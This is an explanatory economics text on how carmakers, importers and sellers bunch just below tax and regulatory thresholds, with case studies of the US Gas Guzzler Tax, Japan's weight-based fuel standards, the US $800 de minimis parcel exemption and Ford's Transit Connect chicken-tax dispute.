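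For 1999 to 2007, the EPA published unrounded test results for all vehicles, so Sallee and Slemrod could calculate the tax ratings that untaxed vehicles would have had. They did this for 5,422 passenger cars that were too efficient to owe the tax and 3,236 light trucks that were exempt but had the same fuel economy as the taxed cars. Neither group's ratings bunched at .5.

If the test procedure or something about passenger cars made ratings ending in .5 common, they should also be common among the untaxed cars. If engines with poor fuel economy were the cause, such ratings should also be common among the trucks. An alternative explanation would have to apply only to passenger cars below 22.5 miles per gallon, the same vehicles that the tax covers.

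A placebo test is only convincing if it would have detected bunching, and these groups seem large enough for that. If the untaxed cars were spread evenly across the ten decimals, about 1,080 would have ratings ending in .4 or .5. If those cars split 60 to 40 in favor of .5, as the taxed models did, the number at .5 would be more than six standard deviations above the expected half. The taxed group was small in these years, with only 608 cars, and its bunching is noisier than in the full data.

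A direct comparison within the EPA data helps with that problem. Sallee and Slemrod again looked at passenger cars with ratings ending in .3, .4, .5 or .6. Within the range of the tax, 57 per cent of these cars were at .5 or .6, compared with 45 per cent outside it, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

They also examined the ratings that the same kind of vehicle receives under the US Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards, which set a minimum average fuel economy for all the vehicles a manufacturer sells. Each vehicle's CAFE rating is very close to its tax rating, but reaching .5 brings no special benefit because the ratings are averaged without being rounded to whole numbers. Sallee and Slemrod left out the cars that might owe the Gas Guzzler Tax and tested the other 18,045 ratings. Slightly more ended in .5 than in .4, but the difference was not statistically significant,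 and the ten decimals were about equally common overall.

In 1978, before the tax, cars did not bunch just above 22.5 miles per gallon, but by 2004 they clearly did. For 1998 to 2007, a curve fitted to ratings further away predicts that 57 per cent of the cars within one mile per gallon of 22.5 should be above it, but the actual share was 82 per cent. Carmakers may have had a second reason to clear this notch, since doing so also spares a car from being officially labelled a gas guzzler. From 1985, passenger cars rated between 20 and 22.5 abruptly lost market share and exempt light trucks with the same ratings gained it, which suggests that carmakers also avoided the tax by designing some vehicles to count as trucks.

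### A notch made of information

Every new vehicle in the United States also has a label with its city and highway fuel economy in large print. The law requires whole numbers, so 29.49 miles per gallon becomes 29 and 29.50 becomes 30. Sallee and Slemrod call this a presentation notch. No tax depends on it, but buyers see a difference of one mile per gallon between two almost identical cars.

Carmakers also responded to the rounding of ratings on fuel-economy labels. Of the 1,424 vehicles with unrounded highway ratings ending in .4 or .5, 791 were at .5, compared with 712 expected by chance. For city ratings, 742 of 1,382 were at .5, compared with an expected 691. Chrysler, Ford and General Motors bunched more than other carmakers, with 64 per cent of their vehicles near a city notch on the better side. They sold a larger share of their cars in the United States than foreign firms did, so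 they had more to gain from changes made for the American label. They may also have become better at small adjustments because they were often close to the CAFE minimum.

Untaxed cars and light trucks can still serve as placebo groups even though they have these labels too, because the label figures came from a different calculation than the tax rating. From 1986 until it introduced a new procedure in 2008, the EPA multiplied the city result by 0.9 and the highway result by 0.78 for the labels, because drivers had been getting lower fuel economy than the labels showed. It also rounded the two figures separately, whereas the tax rating combines them. A car just above a rounding point on its label could therefore have a tax rating with any decimal.

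Sallee and Slemrod used tax notches and label notches to estimate what one more mile per gallon on the label is worth. In the EPA data, each extra $100 of tax at a notch was associated with a 1.36 percentage point increase in the share of cars on the lower-tax side. The bunching at label notches matched what a tax notch of about $400 to $750 would produce. Yet for a typical car, the fuel saved by one more mile per gallon was worth only about $385 in the city and $165 on the highway.

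These estimates are shaky. The conversion from bunching to dollars depends on the notch at 22.5 mpg, where carmakers may be avoiding the stigma of the tax as well as its cost. Taxed models also sell in small numbers, so they probably bunch less for a given saving than ordinary cars would, which would make the label notches look more valuable than they are. Still, the bunching suggests that carmakers think buyers look at the label.

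### Canada's surprise

In March 2007, Canada introduced a scheme that paid buyers of efficient vehicles and taxed inefficient ones. Ordinary cars that used 5.5 litres of petrol or less per 100 kilometres qualified for a rebate of 2,000 Canadian dollars, which fell in steps to zero above 6.5 litres. A levy began at 13 litres and rose by 1,000 dollars with each litre, up to 4,000. The announcement apparently surprised carmakers, who had already designed and tested their 2007 models. They had only until about the autumn to adjust the 2008 models, so they could respond only with late changes.

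Sallee and Slemrod matched 812 models across the two years. Forty-six moved to a different rebate or tax bracket, 41 of them to a better one. A general improvement in fuel economy could have produced much of this, so they compared models by how close they had been to a better bracket. Among those within 0.3 litres of one in 2007, 28 per cent improved by at least 0.3 litres, compared with 13.5 per cent of the others. The same test showed a similar gap at 0.2 litres but no clear difference at 0.1 litres.

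Fifty-six models that had been within 0.3 litres of a better bracket had a different rating in 2008. Of these, 26 ended up at the new bracket's edge or up to 0.2 litres inside it, and only three fell short by 0.2 litres or less. If carmakers had been improving their cars without regard to the brackets, near misses should have been about as common as narrow successes.

### What the notches cost

Raising a car from 14.4 to 14.5 miles per gallon saves some fuel, but a notch can lead a carmaker to spend far more on the improvement than it is worth. The Gas Guzzler Tax falls by an average of about $800 for each mile per gallon, so a smooth version would cut the tax by about $80 for every tenth. With notches, a carmaker that improves a car from .4 to .5 saves $800 for a single tenth, equivalent to a subsidy of $8,000 per mile per gallon. Improving from .3 to .5 saves the same $800, or $4,000 per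 mile per gallon, and improving from .5 to .9 saves nothing.

Sallee and Slemrod assume that society gains $800 from each extra mile per gallon, so that a smooth subsidy of $800 would be ideal. A carmaker offered a subsidy of t will make every improvement that costs less than t. If the costs are spread evenly between zero and t, they average t/2, and society's net gain from each extra mile per gallon is

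e − t/2

where e is the benefit to society. With both at $800, the net gain is $400. The average implied subsidy that carmakers actually responded to was $4,720, according to Slemrod, who gives the figure from the version of the study published in 2012. The average cost of the improvements would then be $2,360, and society loses $1,560 on each extra mile per gallon.

Cars gained very little fuel economy in this way, so the loss per car is small. In the 2010 version, which has a slightly higher average subsidy, the estimated loss is $10.50 for each car sold in the range of the tax, while a smooth subsidy would have produced a gain of $2.70 from late changes. In the published version, the loss is five times the gain, and Sallee and Slemrod conclude that notches are an inefficient substitute for smooth policies.

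The $800 benefit is inferred from the tax schedule, not measured from the harm done by burning fuel. The late changes would be worthwhile if a mile per gallon were worth more than $2,360 to society. They would also break even at $800 if the typical change were half a mile per gallon, because the same tax saving would then correspond to a larger gain in fuel economy. Sallee and Slemrod assume changes of one or two tenths of a mile per gallon, which fits the lack of any shortage at .2, although the excess at .7 suggests that some were larger. Their calculation also leaves out any effect of the tax on a car's original design, which could be much more important.

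### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan's fuel-economy standards gave carmakers a reason to make some cars heavier, because the target fell in steps as a car's weight rose. Under the schedule in force from 2001 to 2008, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car just under 1,520 kilograms and 10.5 for a car of 1,520 kilograms. A manufacturer had to meet the average target for the cars it sold, so it could make compliance easier by adding a few kilograms to a car just below a step.

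*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) examined every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,100 and 1,700 a year. It sorted the models into 10-kilogram bins and found sharp piles at the steps. There were 3.75 times as many models at 1,520 kilograms as a fitted curve predicted, and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kilograms. When the government introduced a new schedule in 2009 with more steps, closer together, the piles moved to the new steps. Customers' tastes or the weight of standard parts can't easily explain that move.

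Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers made about 10 per cent of models heavier to reach a step, by an average of 110 kilograms. The estimated share depends mainly on the height of the piles, but the estimated weight gain depends on what the extra cars would otherwise have weighed, which nobody can observe. In Pakistan, the shortage of incomes just above each notch gave some indication of where the extra incomes below it had come from. The Japanese data have no obvious gaps below the steps, so the extra cars probably came from a wide range of weights.

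Ito and Sallee assume that no car moved up by more than one step. Most steps in the old schedule were 250 kilograms wide, so if the cars that moved came evenly from the whole range, their average increase would be 125 kilograms whatever the carmakers had done. The main estimates are close to this figure, although they use the shape of the distribution instead of assuming an even spread. Under the new schedule, where most steps are only 110 or 120 kilograms wide, the estimated increases are mostly between 50 and 70 kilograms. Ito and Sallee call their figures conservative because some cars may have moved further, but the figures clearly depend heavily on the width of the steps.

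Extra weight protects the people inside a car but endangers everyone else in a collision. Ito and Sallee combined their estimates with American research on vehicle weight and deaths, and valued each life at $9.3 million. By their rough estimate, the added weight costs about $2,000 for each car made heavier, or $1 billion a year, and causes roughly 100 additional deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars.

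### Moving the target and moving the category

Histograms of car weight in Japan and fuel economy in the United States look much alike, with cars piled up just on the favourable side of each line. But an American carmaker that fits lighter parts to reach 14.5 miles per gallon has improved fuel economy, as Congress wanted, even if the improvement was too small or too expensive, whereas a Japanese carmaker that adds weight to reach 1,520 kilograms has changed only which target applies. The heavier car will burn more fuel unless something else changes too.

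Ito and Sallee call fuel economy the targeted characteristic and weight the secondary attribute. Changing either one is a real response, because the car itself changes, so separating real responses from relabelling is not enough to tell whether a response serves the law's purpose. It also matters which one people changed. Bunching in a secondary attribute is much more likely to work against that purpose, because nobody wrote the rule to encourage changes in it.

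A subsidy introduced in 2009 was worth about $1,000 to buyers of any model that met the new fuel-economy target for its weight. Carmakers could qualify a model that fell short by improving its fuel economy, making it heavy enough for an easier target, or doing some of both. Ito and Sallee followed 675 models from 2008 to 2012 and found that most of the ordinary cars that gained the subsidy had increased in both fuel economy and weight.

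Most of the kei-cars that gained the subsidy, by contrast, improved their fuel economy and became slightly lighter. Kei-cars are very small cars with engines below 0.66 litres. The target hardly varies across the weights of most kei-cars, so extra weight would have done little to help them qualify. Their buyers may care more about fuel than other buyers do, so they are not a perfect placebo group. But kei-cars had also bunched in weight at the steps of the older schedule, which suggests that their makers were willing to add weight when they gained from it.

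The weight-based target is easier for heavy cars in order to make costs more equal, since meeting a single national standard would cost much more for a large car than for a small one. Ito and Sallee simulated a rule that required every model to meet the target for its weight. Average fuel consumption fell by 0.76 litres per 100 kilometres, but cars became 33 kilograms heavier on average, and the added weight accounted for about 30 per cent of the cost of compliance. The rule still did better than a single standard that every car had to meet. A single standard with trading did best. Under that policy, makers of large cars could pay makers of small ones to beat the standard, and nobody gained by adding weight.

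## The $800 parcel exemption: bunching when a threshold moves

When Japan moved the steps in its weight-based standard, car weights bunched at the new steps. A change in US customs law allows a similar test, with a comparison group that the Japanese case lacked. Under the de minimis exemption, anyone in the United States could import a limited value of goods a day without paying a tariff. The limit rose from $200 to $800 in March 2016 and stayed there until 2025.

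Congress created the exemption in 1938 for goods worth $1 or less, because collecting tiny duties cost more than it brought in. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Merchandise* (2026) traces the later increases, to $5 in 1978, $200 in 1993 and then $800. By then online shops could send orders straight from Chinese warehouses to American homes, and the number of exempt parcels rose from 139 million in 2015 to 1.36 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. The American limit was unusually high. Serletis's *U.S. Section 321 Imports Surge with Rising E-commerce Shipments From China* (2023) gives limits of €150 for the European Union and £135 for Britain.

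### A parcel at $799 and a parcel at $801

*The Value of De Minimis Imports* (Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, 2024), the main study of the threshold, puts the typical tariff on consumer goods from China after the change at 15.3 per cent and the cost of getting a parcel through customs at $23.19. Most of that cost is a customs broker's fee for preparing paperwork that exempt parcels did not need.

A Chinese parcel worth $799 owed nothing. For one worth $801, the tariff and handling came to

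0.153 × $801 + $23.19 = $145.74

The tariff applied to the whole value, so $800 was a quantity notch, like the bracket limits in Pakistan. In online trade the seller usually pays these charges, and so would receive $799 for the first parcel and $655.26 for the second. The seller would have to price a parcel at about $972 to receive as much as from one priced at exactly $800.

For parcels from other countries, the typical tariff was only 2.1 per cent. The seller of an $801 parcel paid $40.01 in charges, more than half of it for handling, and could make up for that by raising the price to about $841.

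### Parcels that only passed through

US trade statistics leave out exempt parcels, so Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal obtained confidential records from three express carriers. The records cover about 350 million exempt parcels between 2014 and 2022. In 2021 they included 15 per cent of all exempt parcels and 36 per cent of their total value. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal also used a freedom of information request to get customs data on every parcel worth less than $1,500 in one week of December each year from 2017.

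The carriers also flew parcels through the United States to other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These parcels never cleared US customs, so the US threshold did not apply to them. They show how parcel values were changing for reasons other than the threshold, such as the growth of online shopping.

Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal sorted the parcels into $10 bins by declared value. In simplified form, they calculated for each bin

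(US parcels after ÷ US parcels before) ÷ (OECD parcels after ÷ OECD parcels before)

where "before" and "after" refer to March 2016. Suppose that in the bin just below $800, parcels to the United States tripled while parcels to other OECD countries doubled. The result is 1.5, or 50 per cent more American parcels than the comparison predicts. If both doubled in the bin just above $800, the result there is 1. The actual estimates use logarithms and adjust for each carrier's volume of parcels by origin, destination and month.

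Before the change, the distribution of American parcels was smooth around $800. Afterwards, a bunch appeared just below $800 and the bunch at $200 shrank. Measured against the OECD parcels, there were 24 per cent fewer parcels in the $100 above the new threshold than in the $100 below it. For parcels from China, the drop was 63 per cent. One would expect a stronger response there because Chinese goods faced much higher tariffs.

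A single histogram of American parcels after the change would have given a less accurate estimate of the threshold's effect. It shows a 34 per cent drop above $800, but part of that drop would exist without any threshold, because expensive parcels are rarer than cheap ones. It also can't rule out that $799 is a popular price. A popular price would have produced a bunch before 2016 too, and probably among the OECD parcels, whose distribution was smooth around $800 in both periods.

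Only one of the three carriers supplied records from before 2016, and adjusting for each carrier's volume does not remove differences in how valuable its parcels are. Tariffs on Chinese goods also rose from 4 per cent to 15.3 per cent between the two periods, which affected only the American parcels. These weaknesses in the design could have altered the amount of bunching, but they can't easily explain why it appeared at $800 and shrank at $200.

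### Cutting the price

The comparison is good evidence that the threshold caused the bunching. It does not show how the parcels got below $800, because every method of doing so became worthwhile at the same time.

Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal think that sellers cut their prices. In their model each seller offers a slightly different product and, without tariffs, charges

cost × σ / (σ − 1)

where σ is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. They estimate σ at 4.42 for sellers in China and 1.81 for sellers elsewhere. With 4.42, the normal price is 29 per cent above cost.

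Take an invented Chinese seller whose product costs $700 to make and ship, and who would sell 1,000 of them at $800. The model gives these results:

| Situation | Price | Parcels sold | Profit per parcel | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tariffs or fees on anything | $905 | 581 | $205 | $119,000 |
| Seller pays the tariff and handling | $1,103 | 241 | $211 | $51,000 |
| Seller cuts the price to the threshold | $800 | 1,000 | $100 | $100,000 |

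The seller does much better by cutting the price to $800 than by paying the charges. According to the model's formulas, every Chinese seller with costs between about $619 and $761 should also charge $800, and none should charge above $800 but below about $1,198.

The carriers' records contain many parcels in that range. The model therefore includes "naive" sellers, who ignore the chance to save by bunching. They stand in for the frictions that kept Pakistani taxpayers in dominated regions. In the model, the sellers who respond to the threshold ship only 32 per cent of parcels from China.

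A higher elasticity implies a smaller bunch here, whereas in Pakistan it implied a larger one. If buyers are very sensitive to price, sellers already charge little more than cost and have little room to cut prices. The estimate of 1.81 for the rest of the world implies that sellers normally charge more than twice what a parcel costs them. That seems high for ordinary online retail, though the model's costs exclude fixed expenses such as design and advertising. As in Pakistan, both estimates also depend on an assumed distribution, in this case of sellers' costs, and are much less certain than the finding that parcels bunched.

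### Splitting orders and declaring false values

Buyers could also have stayed below $800 by dividing their purchases. The law barred splitting a single order into several shipments to avoid duty, but it was hard to stop a buyer from placing two smaller orders on different days.

Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal used the number of items in each parcel to check whether buyers were splitting large orders. If so, parcels just below $800 should contain noticeably fewer items than those just above, but after 2016 the difference was only 3 per cent. Single-item parcels, which made up about three-quarters of exempt parcels at the two carriers that recorded item counts, bunched in much the same way as the rest. Splitting two-item orders could produce that pattern only if many of the items were worth almost $800 each.

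Other checks deal with changes in who was shipping what:

- Shippers might have used different carriers for parcels above $800, but the customs data cover all carriers and show a drop of 36 per cent.
- The mix of products might have changed at the threshold, but the bunch remained when the two economists grouped parcels into 100 types by their descriptions.
- Businesses might have placed more of the orders near $800, but at the carrier that recorded street addresses, the share going to homes did not jump at the line.

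False declarations are harder to exclude, because the running variable is the value the sender declares. A seller could charge $905, write $799 on the form and look the same in the histogram as one who had cut the price to $799. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal reply that customs officers audit exempt parcels and punish undervaluation, that carriers may inspect parcels themselves, and that extra insurance pays out only on the declared value. These are reasons to expect less lying, but they don't measure it. Serletis warns that nobody verifies the declared values, particularly for parcels sent by post, and U.S. Customs and Border Protection describes many exempt parcels in its rule as probably undervalued.

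The bunch would not show how much lying there was in total either. Someone willing to lie could declare a $905 camera at $50, far from the threshold. Only liars who wanted the smallest and most believable lie would declare a value just below $800.

Sellers might also have made the product slightly worse, for example by leaving out an accessory, and charged less for it. This would be a real response, but the model assumes a lower price for the same product. Sorting parcels into 100 broad types would not detect the difference. The data contain no price histories for individual products, so the price cuts remain an inference.

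### Who loses when a seller bunches

If sellers did cut their prices, American buyers gained from the bunching, so it was not pure waste. In the example, buyers pay $800 for something that would cost $905 if there were no tariffs, and the foreign seller's profit falls from $119,000 to $100,000. Economists call this a terms-of-trade gain, meaning that a country gets its imports more cheaply.

An ordinary tariff cannot achieve this in the model, because sellers keep the same percentage markup and pass the whole tariff on to buyers. With a threshold, going one dollar over costs the seller about $145, so holding the price down is worthwhile. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal prove that a tariff with a threshold can leave the importing country better off than free trade, provided enough sellers have costs low enough to stay at or below the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the government's tariff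 revenue and lets sellers who had bunched at the old limit raise their prices.

A price cut uses up no materials or labour, whereas carmakers facing the Gas Guzzler Tax spent more on late engineering changes than the saved fuel was worth. But much of the American gain is the foreign seller's loss, so the benefit would be smaller if everyone were counted.

The argument also fails for the other ways of getting below the threshold. When a seller charges $905 and declares $799, the buyer gets no discount and the government loses the duty. When a buyer splits an order, the extra postage is a real cost. The amount of surplus the threshold transferred therefore depends on how many of the bunched parcels reflected true price cuts, and we can't tell that number from the carriers' records.

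Few parcels were near $800, since the average exempt parcel was worth $134. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal estimate that abolishing the exemption would cost the United States $10.9 billion a year, mostly because of handling costs on cheap parcels. With no handling fee, they estimate a loss of $1.1 billion.

### The end of the exemption

President Trump suspended the exemption for Chinese goods on 2 May 2025. In July Congress voted to abolish it from 1 July 2027, and on 29 August Trump suspended it for almost all other goods. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law Trump had used for his tariffs did not authorise them. The ruling did not address the exemption, and Trump continued the suspension the same day.

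In June 2026 U.S. Customs and Border Protection also suspended the exemption under its own legal powers and issued a separate rule for postal shipments, *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Mail Shipments* (2026). In August a trade court rejected a challenge to Trump's suspension (AFP, *Trump allowed to suspend de minimis exemption, U.S. court rules*, 2026). The government has since postponed some new paperwork for postal parcels until 20 January 2027 (Choudhury, *US delays small imports rule that raised alarm over prescription drug costs*, 2026), but the exemption has not returned.

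With no exemption, nobody has a reason to stay just below $800, so the bunch should disappear. No published study appears to have checked whether it has. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal's data end in 2022. The customs agency has released totals, which Supply Chain Dive puts at more than $1 billion in duty from over 246 million parcels in 2025, but the totals do not show how many parcels fell into each value range.

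Comparing histograms from before and after the suspension could mislead, because the kinds of parcels being sent may also have changed. S&P Global (2025) quotes an analyst who saw many businesses switch from individual parcels to bulk shipments that summer. Comparing Chinese parcels with others between the two suspension dates would be better. For almost four months, parcels from most countries could still enter duty-free below $800 while Chinese parcels could not, so the bunch should have vanished from the Chinese parcels first.

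Even that result would not show how sellers had been getting below the line. A seller who had lied would also lose the reason to declare $799, and would now save duty by understating any value. Prices on the shopping sites would be more informative, because sellers who had cut their prices to $800 would have reason to raise them again.

Costa Rica may be an easier place to run the test. In May 2021 it unintentionally abolished a $500 exemption by adopting a regional customs code. Argente, Méndez and Van Patten (2026), in *De Minimis as a Constraint on Retail Market Power*, find that the value of consumers' direct imports fell by about half. They study prices in local shops, not bunching, but their customs records cover individual parcels from 2019 to 2024, before and after the change.

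## Ford's Transit Connect: designing a product to fit a tariff category

Every parcel has a declared value, so researchers can plot parcels on a scale and see what happens near $800. The US tariff on vehicles depends instead on what kind of vehicle arrives. The duty is 2.5 per cent on vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons" and 25 per cent on vehicles for carrying goods. For a van worth $20,000, the two rates give

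0.025 × $20,000 = $500 as a passenger vehicle

0.25 × $20,000 = $5,000 as a goods vehicle

From 2009 to 2013, Ford imported a small delivery van, the Transit Connect, from its factory in Turkey. It put a rear seat in every van, declared the vans as passenger vehicles and paid the lower tariff rate. A contractor then took the seats out before the vans left the port. This saved $4,500 on a $20,000 van, less the cost of fitting and scrapping the seat.

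The main facts of the dispute over these vans come from the U.S. Court of International Trade's 2017 decision in *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*. The 25 per cent rate, still nicknamed the chicken tax, dates from a trade war in the 1960s, when Europe raised its duty on American chicken and the United States responded with a duty on European trucks.

### A seat for the voyage

Ford already sold the vehicle in Europe as a cargo van and as a "double-cab-in-van" with a second row of seats. It based the American model on the double cab, strengthened it to meet US safety rules, and sold it as a five-person wagon and as a van that reached buyers with two front seats and a cargo floor. Ford built both to order on one production line, and a digit in the identification number showed which vehicles would have their rear seats removed.

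Ford made the vans' rear seat cheaper over time. The first vans, in 2009, had a two-person version of the seat that Ford later used in the wagon, built to last about 150,000 miles. During the 2010 model year, Ford dropped the head restraints and the mechanism that held the folded seat in place. In late 2010 it removed four of the seven wires in the backrest and switched to a cheaper grey fabric that did not match the front seats. An engineer at the Turkish factory had asked Ford's safety office whether such changes would need testing, explaining that "these seats will be scrapped in US, will not be used anytime" but adding that they still had to meet the requirements.

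After the vans cleared customs, workers at the port unbolted the rear seat, removed its belts, fixed a steel panel over the footwell and laid a cargo mat. In some vans they also replaced the side windows with solid panels. The Federal Circuit's appeal ruling, *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019), cites the customs agency's finding that removing the seat took less than a minute and installing the new floor took less than five. Before anyone ordered or built the vans in the disputed shipment, Ford had signed a contract to have every rear seat removed. It had also considered attaching some windows with tape so they would come off more easily.

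Customs officials took years to notice. Between March 2010 and November 2012 they finalised 477 entries of Transit Connects at the passenger rate. They did not review 446 of these at all, and no import specialist inspected the vehicles in the other 31. In the winter of 2011 to 2012, staff in Baltimore happened to include one of the vans in a review for a colleague's training, and noticed that the cargo version seemed to have no rear seat. The agency decided in January 2013 that the vans were goods vehicles. Ford sued over a single shipment that arrived on 26 December 2011.

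### The condition of the goods and the purpose of the vehicle

US customs officers must classify goods by their condition on arrival. The U.S. Court of International Trade traces this rule through several Supreme Court cases, including *United States v. Citroen* (1912), which concerned 37 pearls from France. Their owner had worn them as a necklace before they were shipped loose to the United States, and she had them strung again afterwards. Customs wanted to charge the duty for "pearls set or strung", but the Supreme Court disagreed because the pearls were loose on arrival, whatever their past use or the owner's plans. The Court also said that importers may not escape a duty "by resort to disguise or artifice".

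Courts apply a more specific test to vehicles, which comes from *Marubeni America Corp. v. United States* (1994). The case concerned the Nissan Pathfinder, a sport utility vehicle developed from a pickup truck. The appeals court held that a passenger vehicle must be designed more for people than for goods. Courts judge this by structural features such as the body, chassis and suspension, and by auxiliary features such as seats, belts and footwells.

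The Pathfinder qualified. Nissan had moved the fuel tank and spare tyre to make room for rear passengers, which reduced the cargo space. The rear seats reclined and folded, but owners could not remove them.

International guidance, which does not bind American courts, lists five signs of a passenger vehicle:

- seats with safety equipment behind the driver, or permanent fittings for them
- windows along the rear sides
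- side or rear doors with windows
- no permanent barrier behind the front seats
- comfort features such as carpet and interior lights

Ford's van had some version of all five when it landed in Baltimore.

### Two courts and one van

In 2017 the U.S. Court of International Trade ruled for Ford. The van shared its chassis with the Ford Focus, a passenger car, and most of its structure with the wagon, which customs still accepted as a passenger vehicle. The rear seat was cheaper but "still a seat", with belts, foam and fittings for a child seat. The parts missing from the folding mechanism had mainly helped owners carry cargo, so removing them did not make the seat worse for passengers.

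The court considered Ford's plan to remove the seat irrelevant, because the vans had to be judged as they arrived. It also disregarded Ford's wish to save duty, because the Supreme Court had long allowed manufacturers to design goods for a lower rate. The court rejected the government's argument that the seat was a disguise, reasoning that disguise concerns how goods appear and that Ford had built and installed an actual seat.

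The Federal Circuit reversed this decision in 2019, mainly because of the word "designed", which means "intended" or "planned" in the dictionary definition used in *Marubeni*. The judges concluded that the tariff category itself requires a court to consider what a vehicle is meant for, and therefore why the manufacturer chose its features.

The judges agreed that the van's structure favoured Ford, but they called the seats "sham rear seats" that Ford had always meant to remove. The evidence about use also counted strongly against Ford. Its market research found that the vehicle had "little appeal" for personal use, its brochure advertised up to 129.6 cubic feet of cargo space, and every buyer of these vans received a two-seater.

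The judges said this was consistent with *Citroen* because they were considering Ford's goals before importation. But they relied heavily on what happened afterwards at the port as evidence of what Ford had planned. That inference is strong here because Ford had already signed the removal contract. It would be much weaker for a company that imported wagons, failed to sell them and then converted them into vans.

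The appeal ruling is less convincing about the guidance. It held that the seat did not count because it was not permanent. But under the full text, which the trade court had quoted, such seats may be "removable from anchor points", and permanent fittings without a seat also count. The appeal ruling leaves out the words about removable seats. Those words would not have decided the case, since a seat that an owner can take out is different from one that no owner will ever see. Still, the checklist favoured Ford, and the inquiry into purpose changed the result.

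Ford asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that changes made after importation cannot determine a product's classification unless the tariff category is legally based on use. The U.S. Chamber (2020), a business lobby, supported Ford in a joint brief with the National Association of Manufacturers and called the ruling a departure from settled principles.

The trade court warned that examining the reasons for each step in manufacturing would make customs decisions slower and less uniform. The appeals court replied, in effect, that few categories would be affected, because most product names do not imply a use the way "principally designed for the transport of persons" does. On 29 June 2020 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in force but did not endorse it.

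In March 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the government's penalty claims. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty* describes allegations that Ford misclassified cargo vans from 2009 to 2013 and understated the value of some vehicles. The settlement did not establish liability. Reuters' *Ford to pay $365m in US import tariff evasion case* (2024) quotes a Ford spokesperson who disputed many of the government's descriptions and said the company admitted no liability.

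The payment equals the extra duty on about 81,000 vans worth $20,000 each. The government cited hundreds of thousands of vehicles but did not count the vans separately from the vehicles that Ford had allegedly undervalued, so it is unclear whether the scheme cost Ford more than it saved.

The government's allegations also cover the first vans, which had the durable seat, so in its view even a well-made seat was a sham if Ford always intended to remove it. The courts never decided that point, because the vans in the disputed shipment all had the cheapest version of the seat.

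### Design, disguise and false declaration

Tariff engineering, or designing a product to fit a lower-duty category, remains lawful in the United States. The U.S. Court of International Trade gives two examples. In 1881 the Supreme Court accepted sugar that its makers had darkened with molasses because lighter sugar carried a higher duty. Ten years later it accepted garments made of 94 per cent wool and 6 per cent cotton, although the manufacturer had added the cotton only to avoid the rate for pure wool. In both cases the product itself was different, and the importer did not hide what it was.

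Disguising goods means concealing what they are, as in an 1890 tobacco case where an importer had packed high-quality leaf inside a bale of poor leaf and tried to pay the lower rate on all of it. Other cases are less clear-cut. In 1892 the Supreme Court let an importer bring in gunstocks as parts, although he had arranged for someone else to import the barrels. Five years later an appeals court applied the rate for complete guns when the stocks and barrels arrived on one ship for one importer.

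In a false declaration, the importer gives the wrong code or value without changing the goods. Examples include Ford's alleged undervaluation of some vehicles and the miscoding that economists have looked for in Hong Kong's exports to China. Penalties can be large. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Settles Suit for Misclassification of Chinese Automotive Components* reports that, after nearly ten years of litigation, the government collected over $53 million from the importer Wanxiang America, including more than $30 million in penalties.

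Temporary changes to a product are the hardest to classify. The company Heartland added molasses to sugar syrup so that more than 6 per cent of its dissolved solids were not sugar, which kept the syrup outside an import quota. It removed the molasses after importation. Customs first accepted this, then reversed its decision when American sugar producers complained. An appeals court upheld the agency in 2001, but only because it deferred to the agency's reading of the tariff. One judge went further and called the syrup a "fictitious product", since adding and removing the molasses served no commercial purpose.

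Customs officials have applied similar reasoning to clothes. In 1986 they classified some overalls as shorts because the buyer would remove the bib and throw it away.

In Ford's case, the trade court rejected this approach, and the Federal Circuit found it unnecessary to decide whether the seat was a disguise, so the legal status of a removable feature remains uncertain for categories that do not imply a use. A change can't be unlawful merely because it is temporary, since the importer in *Citroen* won even though the pearls became a necklace again.

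Ford's seat is also hard to classify as either a real or a relabelling response. Ford physically changed the van, but only until it cleared customs, and the change had much the same effect as writing a different code on the form.

### Evidence without a histogram

Heartland's syrup had a running variable, the percentage of its dissolved solids that were not sugar. A researcher with laboratory results for many shipments could look for bunching just above 6 per cent.

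Ford's vehicles also had a numerical rating, their maximum loaded weight, but it was no help because both were far below the five-tonne line. The van was rated at 5,005 pounds (about 2.3 tonnes) and the wagon at 4,965, and the guidance treats any rating below five tonnes as typical of passenger vehicles.

The other criteria have no common scale or fixed weights. Even if each of the five signs in the guidance were a yes or no, they would form 32 combinations with no obvious order. A researcher could count the signs, but that would give carpet the same weight as a seat.

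A better method might be to use past rulings to predict how officials would classify each vehicle, then look for a cluster of vehicles just inside the passenger category. This would require many comparable rulings, and each new ruling could change how officials read the criteria.

Courts instead look closely at the history of one product. In Ford's case four kinds of evidence pointed the same way:

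- **Removal.** Ford arranged in advance to scrap every rear seat as soon as the vans had cleared customs.
- **Cost.** Ford kept making the seat cheaper and did no consumer testing of the new versions. Manufacturers cut the cost of many parts, so this would be weak evidence alone.
- **Orders.** Customers ordered two-seat vans, and Ford never sold one with the rear seat in place.
- **Comparison products.** The wagon came off the same production line and kept its seat. In Europe, where the American duty did not apply, Ford sold a plain cargo van.

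The European van suggests what Ford might have sold in America without the chicken tax, much as a counterfactual distribution estimates the incomes people would report without a tax threshold. But Ford did not know how many Americans would want the wagon, and using one body for both models may have made sense even without the tax.

Evidence of this kind can show what one company did and why, but not how many others do the same. A histogram like that of Pakistan's tax returns shows that many people moved below a notch, but not which ones did.

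### Products created by tax lines

Manufacturers sometimes respond to a tax line with a product that people actually use. Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, and manufacturers introduced a three-wheeled motorcycle with long benches for up to eight passengers. Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, the reverse of the American pattern, and buyers there could soon get a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back.

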